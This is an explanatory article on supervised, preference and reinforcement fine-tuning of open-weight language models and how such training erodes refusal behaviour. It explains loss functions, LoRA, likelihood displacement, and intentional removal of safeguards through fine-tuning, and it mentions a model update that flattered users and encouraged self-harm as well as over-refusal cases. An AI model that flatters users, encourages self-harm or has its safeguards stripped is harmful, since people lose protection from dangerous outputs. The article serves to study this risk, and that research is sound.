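# Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight language models, and how it erodes safety behaviour

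## Open-weight chat models and how they learn to refuse

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Many are chat models, which answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime. Fine-tuning, which means training a downloaded model further on one's own examples, is cheap and common. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that it can weaken a chat model's refusals, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

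### Tokens, probabilities and parameters

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, gives the size of their vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. For any text so far, the model computes a probability for each of those tokens as the next one. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95, and all the others share the remaining 0.05. A program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

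p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response. The model generates a refusal the same way as any other response. For some requests, it assigns most of the probability to responses that open with words like "I can't help with that". If training shifts enough of that probability to openings that comply, the model answers the same request.

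The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion of them in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Training adjusts the parameters so that some texts become more probable, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, uses this difference to distinguish instruction tuning from in-context learning. Knowledge, tone and caution are all stored in the same parameters, so there is no separate safety component that a user could leave untouched while training the rest.

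### From pretrained model to chat model

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, including the data, so their path from raw text to chat model is unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first training phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and other sources. The second phase used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the third used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to prepare the model for long documents. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

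Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The Olmo team used three methods in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Finally, a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, scores several of the model's own answers and reinforces the better ones. Free toolkits offer users the same three methods.

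Refusals enter with the SFT and DPO data. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers directly, 110,295 of the 2,152,112 SFT prompts come from three safety collections, about 5 per cent. In the DPO data the figure is 26,671 of 259,922, about 10 per cent. The prompts for reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety collection among them. Ettinger and colleagues also report a safety score after each stage, on which higher is better:

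| Olmo 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (83.6 after a longer run) |

After SFT, later training stages change the Instruct models' safety scores by about three points at most. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, start far lower and improve. The score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, still without a safety dataset in the training data. Training with other aims can therefore change a safety score substantially, and the increase here was incidental.

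Other developers divide safety work between training stages differently. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the gpt-oss pretraining data. It then taught refusals in post-training with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, lists safety as one of three targets of the model's DPO stage. Its developers found that training the model to prefer human-written refusals made it refuse too much and lose other abilities, because those refusals were so improbable under the model. Using the model's own refusals instead did not have these side effects.

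Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, but how much this explains of their behaviour after fine-tuning is disputed. The 2024 LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* reported that three pretrained models refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90 per cent for their chat versions. It counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Commenters objected that at least two of the three had not really been trained on plain web text. They noted that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material from its pretraining data, and that the next generation of Qwen was pretrained partly on instruction examples and text from earlier Qwen models, so the Qwen model in the test may have been too. These objections don't fully explain the finding, because LLaMA 1, whose data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, though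 often by claiming not to know the answer or not to be able to help.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the internal activity of Olmo 3 instead of its replies. Subtracting the average activity on requests the model answers from the average on requests it refuses gives a direction, which can be compared between models. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the pretrained model's direction and the chat model's was 0.155, while chance alone would produce values up to about 0.07. The pretrained model therefore had a weak forerunner of the signal, and post-training built most of it. Both results can be true, since they concern different models and a pretrained model may well produce refusals without the mechanism that chat training later installs. On either account, the step from refusing half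 the time to refusing nearly always comes from post-training, which is a small part of the whole training process.

Some researchers therefore try to teach safety earlier. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), regular reflections on safety during pretraining cut a pretrained model's rate of harmful completions from 9.89 to 2.92 per cent, and a variant cut it to 1.01 per cent. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that saw either safety text or ordinary web text in the last stretch of pretraining. In a check on Pythia-1B, a small research model, the refusal rate after later DPO was 69.1 per cent for the version that saw safety text and 59.0 per cent for the version that saw web text.

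### What safety behaviour covers

Safety behaviour mainly means refusing harmful requests, but it also includes avoiding toxic language, treating groups of people without bias and keeping personal information private. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for disallowed content, for fairness and bias, and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Research on fine-tuning concentrates on refusal, mostly because refusals are easier to count than the other behaviours.

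A refusal is not always the best reply, however. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative standard that lets a model answer an unsafe request by explaining the dangers and pointing to useful resources, as long as it gives no details that someone could use to do harm. Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* records a model that declined to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on harmful ones even though it would be useless.

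### Why people fine-tune, and why the developer cannot step in

A released chat model is made for general use, but a firm may need it to handle the vocabulary of insurance claims, return answers in a fixed format that other software can read, or write in the firm's own tone. Fine-tuning can do all three, and the gains on a narrow task are often large. Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions from 48 to 74 per cent, and raised a much smaller Llama model's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 42 to 87 per cent.

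Cost is another reason, since a small model with the right training can replace a larger one whose provider charges for every use. The training need not cost much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their experiments with LoRA on a single rented graphics processor. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, typically less than 1 per cent of the total. Running a model on one's own machine also keeps the data there, which matters to a hospital with patient records. Fine-tuning is already widespread. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that users download TRL, a free training library, 3 million times a month.

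The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it and for what, but nobody can recall an open-weight file after publication (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Developers can publish filters alongside an open model, but users can switch them off. Any safeguard that is to last in a downloaded copy therefore has to be in the weights, which fine-tuning changes.

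### Safety erosion and its three cases

Safety erosion is a decline in a model's safety behaviour, especially its refusal of harmful requests, caused by later training. The baseline is the released chat model that the user starts fine-tuning from. If that model rarely refused harmful requests, it has little safety behaviour to lose. Three cases should be kept separate because they differ in what the data contain and in what the person training the model wants.

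*Benign fine-tuning* uses data without harmful content, and the user does not intend to weaken safety. For example, a model trained on school mathematics or customer emails can start answering requests that it used to refuse. Casper and colleagues list both benign and adversarial fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe on release. Benign fine-tuning is the main subject here. Nothing these users did would make them suspect a problem, so they will probably not find it unless they test for it.

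*Narrow flawed data* is training data that is bad in one limited respect but damages the model's behaviour more widely. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions the best-known example, a model trained to give insecure coding advice that then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern to models that take images as well as text. The person training the model may not know about the flaw, but a careful reader of the data could find it.

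*Deliberate removal* is training meant to eliminate refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

The line between unintended safety loss and deliberate removal is not perfectly sharp. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the choice of harmless examples affected how much safety a model lost, so a person with bad intentions could pick data that look innocent. That would count as deliberate removal because of the person's intent.

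### Putting numbers on the change

The usual measure is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. Suppose a chat model answers 3 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 18 of the same 100 afterwards. Its harmful response rate has risen sixfold, from 3 to 18 per cent, or by 15 percentage points. Its refusal rate has fallen from 97 to 82 per cent. Both describe the same result, but an 82 per cent refusal rate sounds milder than a sixfold rise in harmful answers.

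Researchers with thousands of replies to classify usually use a safety judge, a model or rule that labels each response as safe or harmful, or as a refusal or compliance. The list of stock phrases in *base llms refuse too* is the simplest kind of judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two trained models, one to detect harmful content (Meta's Llama Guard 3) and one to detect compliance. The compliance figures were generally higher than the harmfulness figures because some replies comply without being harmful.

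Real changes can be much smaller than in the invented example, and fine-tuning can also make harmful replies less common. Llama Guard marked 5.1 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 1,840 harmful requests as harmful before fine-tuning on school mathematics, and 6.9 per cent after it. The same training lowered the share for Qwen 3 4B from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent.

A second quantity, KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measures how far training has moved a model, whatever the direction. It compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. It is the average, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and grows fastest where the trained model gives high probability to tokens that were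 unlikely before.

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can begin with only two tokens. The reference model gives a probability of 0.9 to the token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to the one that opens an answer. After training, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Some training methods include a KL penalty, which penalises this divergence to keep the model near its starting point. But the value depends on the texts used to compute it. If those texts are all mathematics problems, the divergence can stay very small while the model's replies to harmful requests change a great deal.

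## How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the user supplies conversations with the answers they want, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The *SFT Trainer* page of Hugging Face's TRL library documentation calls SFT the simplest and most commonly used way to adapt a language model to a dataset.

### From a conversation to tokens

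A chat model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so a program first has to turn the conversation into one. It uses a chat template, a fixed format supplied with the model that puts control tokens around each message to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. Templates differ even between chat models built on the same pretrained model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two such models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has a pair of instruction tags around each user message, and Zephyr-7B, which opens every turn with a tag for the speaker. Either model performs far worse with the wrong tags.

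When someone chats with the finished model, the template usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. Training examples already contain the answer, so they don't need this extra marker, but they need the right end-of-turn token so that the model learns where to stop.

A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The program also makes a list of labels giving the correct next token for each position. It replaces the label with −100 at every position it should leave out of the loss, and these positions form the loss mask. They include padding (filler tokens that bring short examples up to the length of longer ones) and often the user's messages.

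### The loss

In the forward pass, the model computes next-token probabilities at every position of the example. It does so from the example's own preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. The program then measures how improbable the example answer was:

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, including the template's markup, y is the example answer, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and y_<t is all the answer tokens before it. π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to y_t given the prompt and those earlier tokens. Σ adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities for all tokens outside the mask. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes L zero or greater. L is called the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood, and is measured in nats. Minimising L is the same as maximising the probability of the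 whole answer, the product given earlier. Programs usually divide the sum by the number of tokens counted, so that long answers don't produce a larger loss just because of their length.

Suppose an insurer wants replies that open with "Claim" and a number, but the chat model nearly always opens with "Thank you". If the model assigns "Claim" a probability of 0.01, that token adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, to the loss. A predictable token later in the sentence, with a probability of 0.9, adds only 0.105 nats, so the unexpected token adds as much as about 44 predictable ones.

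### From the loss to new weights

The program next works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L

θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most programs use a refinement called AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent history of its gradients.

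The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1, which is −0.99 for "Claim" and −0.1 for the predictable word. The gradient is therefore about ten times larger for the token the model considered unlikely. For every other token, the gradient equals the token's probability, so training lowers the score of the most probable alternative the most.

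Suppose "Thank" had a probability of 0.90 and "Claim" 0.01, with thousands of unlikely tokens sharing the remaining 0.09. If a step of size 1 changed the scores directly, "Claim" would rise to about 0.06 and "Thank" would fall to about 0.76. Real steps change the weights, which all prompts share. A step that changes how the model opens a letter about an insurance claim can therefore also change how it opens other answers, including refusals.

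### Training on the answer or on the whole text

Developers usually mask the prompt and train the model only on the answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a production model whose developers applied the loss only to the assistant's turns. The model still received the system instructions and user messages as context, but it was not trained to predict them.

Training on the prompt as well gives the model more text to learn from. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes this, leaving out only the template's fixed tokens. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests a compromise that weights prompt tokens between 0 (fully masked) and 1 (unmasked). *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) reviews both approaches and reports that they helped mainly when answers were short.

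Chatterjee and colleagues then varied the weights of both the prompt and the answer in the loss. They trained 525 models: five pretrained models on three datasets, with 35 combinations of weights. The standard setting, which weights the prompt at 0 and the answer at 1, never had the best average score over five benchmarks. Weighting both at 1 was best in one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weighting beat the standard one by an average of 6.55 per cent, but this overstates the benefit, because it compares the best of many settings with a single fixed one, on the same benchmarks used to choose the best. The gain was below 5 per cent in nine of the pairings and above 10 per cent in the other six. Answer-only loss is a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that it is the best choice.

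### Packing short examples

Graphics processors work on blocks of equal length, so short examples are padded, which wastes much of the computation. Krell and Perez (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, found that up to half of the tokens in common language datasets can be padding. Packing avoids this by placing several examples one after another in the same block. The model may then treat an unrelated earlier example as context for the next one. *NSP* (2026), a paper on faster training, describes the standard remedy, which is to mask attention between examples and restart the position count with each one.

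Packing seems to do little harm to model quality. *Packing Analysis* (2024) compares it with padding on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million examples. Results varied slightly by benchmark, but packing scored better on average and made training much shorter. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, reports more mixed results. With packing, a model scored 46.5 instead of 34.7 on hard science questions, but 18.7 instead of 22.0 on a mathematics competition. Its developers concluded that packing did no overall harm, and suspected that worse results elsewhere came from cutting long examples into pieces. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* gives a similar warning about the crudest form of packing, which joins all the examples into one stream and cuts it at fixed intervals.

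### Epochs, batch size and learning rate

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the program averages before each weight update, or step. With 5,000 examples, one epoch has about 313 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 78 at a batch size of 64. The number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate largely determine how far the weights can move.

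O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of all three on Qwen3 and Llama models, using private data from four customers of their company, Baseten. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a run. Of 1,008 planned runs, 38 failed to improve on the starting model, and all 38 used the highest rate tested. Smaller batches reached a lower loss within one epoch because they allowed more steps. The best learning rate hardly depended on batch size.

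On held-out examples from the training task, the loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose through the eighth, but the quality of the models' answers, as graded by another model, held steady or improved. With more epochs, the models often became worse at following general instructions, such as a required format. In the clearest case, Qwen3-8B's score on a test of this ability fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Someone who checked only the quality of the task answers would have seen no reason to stop training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on the training task was generally highest at the last of five epochs, so users who choose a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one with the most training.

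When more data are available, adding new examples works better than repeating the same ones. O'Neill and colleagues made 12 comparisons that held the total number of examples processed constant, such as two passes over 5,000 examples against one pass over 10,000. Training on more examples with fewer passes lowered the held-out loss in all 12, by 16 per cent on average.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It also needs memory for each weight's gradient and for AdamW's running averages, often at higher numerical precision than the weights themselves. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. The small matrices it trains come in pairs, B and A, and their product adjusts a frozen weight matrix W:

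W′ = W + BA

For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so LoRA trains 2 · 4096 · 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but all its rows are combinations of the same 16 rows, which limits the changes it can make to W. Programs multiply BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting that controls the strength of the update. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

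The share of parameters that LoRA trains grows with the rank. O'Neill and colleagues used rank 64 on every linear layer, which meant training between 3.1 and 12.6 per cent of each model's parameters. LoRA also saves computation. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back and N² to find the gradient of W. LoRA skips the last N² and adds 6Nr for its small matrices. In the example above, it needs 67 per cent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

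QLoRA reduces memory further by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, while keeping the small added matrices at higher precision. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model then take about 4 GB instead of 16 GB. Storing the weights in fewer bits rounds them, which introduces small errors, and QLoRA trains the added matrices on top of this rounded model.

Both methods leave the original weights unchanged, so removing the added matrices restores the starting chat model (in its rounded form, with QLoRA). While the matrices are in place, however, the model computes with W + BA, so its behaviour can change even though W is frozen. A small BA can be enough to change its refusals.

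### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

It was long unclear whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. In the original experiments, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 while training 10,000 times fewer parameters. A later study of Llama 2 7B found that LoRA fell behind on code and mathematics at ranks 16 and 64, and that rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

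Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, explain much of the disagreement. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, each with a range of learning rates. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss, on two conditions. First, it had to be applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the parameters. LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse, even with slightly more trained parameters. Second, the added matrices needed enough capacity for the data. They cite an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. At rank 1, LoRA adds 3 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, enough to store about 6 million bits. By that estimate, 10,000 answers of 500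 tokens each would just fit, although learning at such a low rank may be slow. In some tests, LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower held-out loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but the gap was small, with LoRA achieving a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement. The two teams differ more on the learning rate. Schulman and Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues found it was about 33 times. The second figure is rough because they tested only a few widely spaced rates and the loss changed little around the best one.

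The learning rate also complicates comparisons between versions of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), plain LoRA and several proposed improvements all reached about the same peak score once each had a suitable learning rate, and one of them needed a rate less than a tenth of plain LoRA's. If researchers run every version at the same rate, they may conclude that a method is worse when the rate just didn't suit it. The same problem can affect comparisons of how much safety each method preserves.

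Two models can perform equally well on a task and still differ in other respects. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that models trained with either method lost general instruction-following ability at a similar pace as epochs increased, but they did not test refusals.

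### Why no term protects refusals

The standard SFT loss covers only the tokens in the training data. If the dataset consists of insurance letters, the loss does not measure how the model answers a request for help with a crime. Two versions of the model that give the letters the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. The loss also has no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, so only the size and number of training steps, and the limited rank if the user chooses LoRA, restrict how far the model moves from its starting point.

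Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions for others. For a small step on prompt x with answer y, the change in the model's log-probabilities at another prompt x′ is approximately:

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the push at the output from the earlier example, and it is large where the model gives the answer a low probability. K measures how much the gradients for the two prompts overlap, and so how much a weight update for x also changes the scores for x′. A converts those changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If K were zero for every harmful request, training on insurance letters would not affect refusals. But the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, and nothing in the loss keeps K small.

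*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, applies this formula to the first token of the answer, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. An example in a new house style is also likely to change this token the most. Under the formula, whether refusals become rarer depends on the data and the model, as the opposite results of the same mathematics training on Llama and Qwen showed.

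Fine-tuning on one task can change how a model behaves on others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where the correct answer is a single letter or word. Some then answered harmful requests with a single character, although the training data contained no such requests. In O'Neill and colleagues' models, training on one customer's task lowered the average score on each of the other three customers' tasks by between 0.05 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

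## How direct preference optimisation works

Supervised fine-tuning needs good example answers, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Each example in a preference dataset records such a choice as a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived it as a more direct alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

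### The older route

RLHF usually begins with a model that has been through SFT. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links rewards to choices:

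p(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and if one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 73 per cent. The reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is low when the model gives the preferred answer the higher reward.

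Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, normally the SFT model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift into text unlike what the reward model was trained to score, or settle on one high-scoring answer. Gradients can't pass back through the sampling of discrete tokens, so developers use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and updates of limited size make the higher-scoring answers more probable. PPO requires running several networks at once and generating text throughout training.

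### From the reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues kept the objective and eliminated the reward model. For any reward, the following distribution over answers maximises the penalised objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is optimal.

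Nobody can compute Z(x), because it covers every possible text. But solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

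The log ratios in square brackets measure how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The rewards now come from the language model itself, and training resembles ordinary classification. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

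### A worked example

Let β be 0.1. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both log ratios are 0. The margin, the quantity inside σ, is also 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then moves the log ratio to +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 · (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474.

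The gradient shows how the pair affects the next step:

∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

Following the gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−margin) is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and 0.378 at a margin of 0.5, so pairs the model already separates well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's text degenerate.

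The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −3 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, even though the preferred answer would have lost 95 per cent of its original probability.

### What β and the reference model do

In the derivation, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The DPO loss has no separate KL term, so β acts through the margin and the size of the gradient. The gradient is scaled by β · σ(−margin), which starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. When the gap between the log ratios reaches 10, the factor has fallen to 0.027 for β = 0.1 and 0.003 for β = 0.5. Training with a high β therefore separates the answers quickly and then nearly stops, while the updates under a low β stay large enough to move the model further from its reference.

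The push to widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers never quite reaches zero. If annotators always prefer the same answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices perfectly only with an infinite margin, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reviews the resulting concern that DPO may regularise too little and give nearly all the probability to one answer.

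The loss uses the reference model to measure how much the probability of each answer has changed. Without it, a common phrase would score well just because it was already probable. When someone fine-tunes a released chat model, the reference is normally that chat model. If another model wrote the pairs, the reference may assign both answers a low probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore first ran SFT on the preferred answers when they had no SFT model that matched the data.

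DPO compares the model with its reference only on the two answers in each pair, whereas PPO's penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) demonstrates the difference in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL term limited such shifts. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes part of this account, proving that an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero under DPO. But language models give almost every text some probability, so this guarantee offers little protection in practice. The paper still attributes PPO's advantage to its regularisation. Like the SFT loss, the DPO loss does not measure how the model answers harmful requests if the training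 data contain none.

DPO is also usually offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as an advantage that the loss does not depend on how the answers were generated, so users can train on pairs written by another model. But the pairs stay the same as the model changes, so the model may learn to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Online versions sample new answers during training, but something has to judge those answers, which brings back much of the work DPO was designed to avoid.

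### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The −3 and −8 case is realistic. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten preferred answers while training a small Qwen2 model for four epochs, and all ten became steadily less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers fell, so answers outside both groups became more probable.

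In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. It is harmless if the answers that become more likely are equally good, but those answers can also mean the opposite of the preferred ones. In their simplest test, they trained models on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or the initial SFT. The test shows that displacement can occur with a single training example, and it also occurred in models that had skipped SFT.

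Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model represents tokens. A token's score is the product of an internal vector for the text so far and a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the difference between the two token vectors. Suppose these are (−3, 1) for "No" and (−4, 0) for "Never", while "Yes" has (3, 1). The difference is (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 in that direction changes the scores by −0.2 for "No", −0.4 for "Never" and +0.4 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both, because the subtraction removed most of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

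For longer answers, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. This score identified the preference pairs that contributed most to displacement, whereas measures based on shared wording did not. Displacement can also directly affect safety, as when DPO training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

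### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, offers another explanation by extending the formula for how training on one example changes predictions on others. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Making an already improbable token less likely frees very little probability, but it can change the rest of the distribution considerably.

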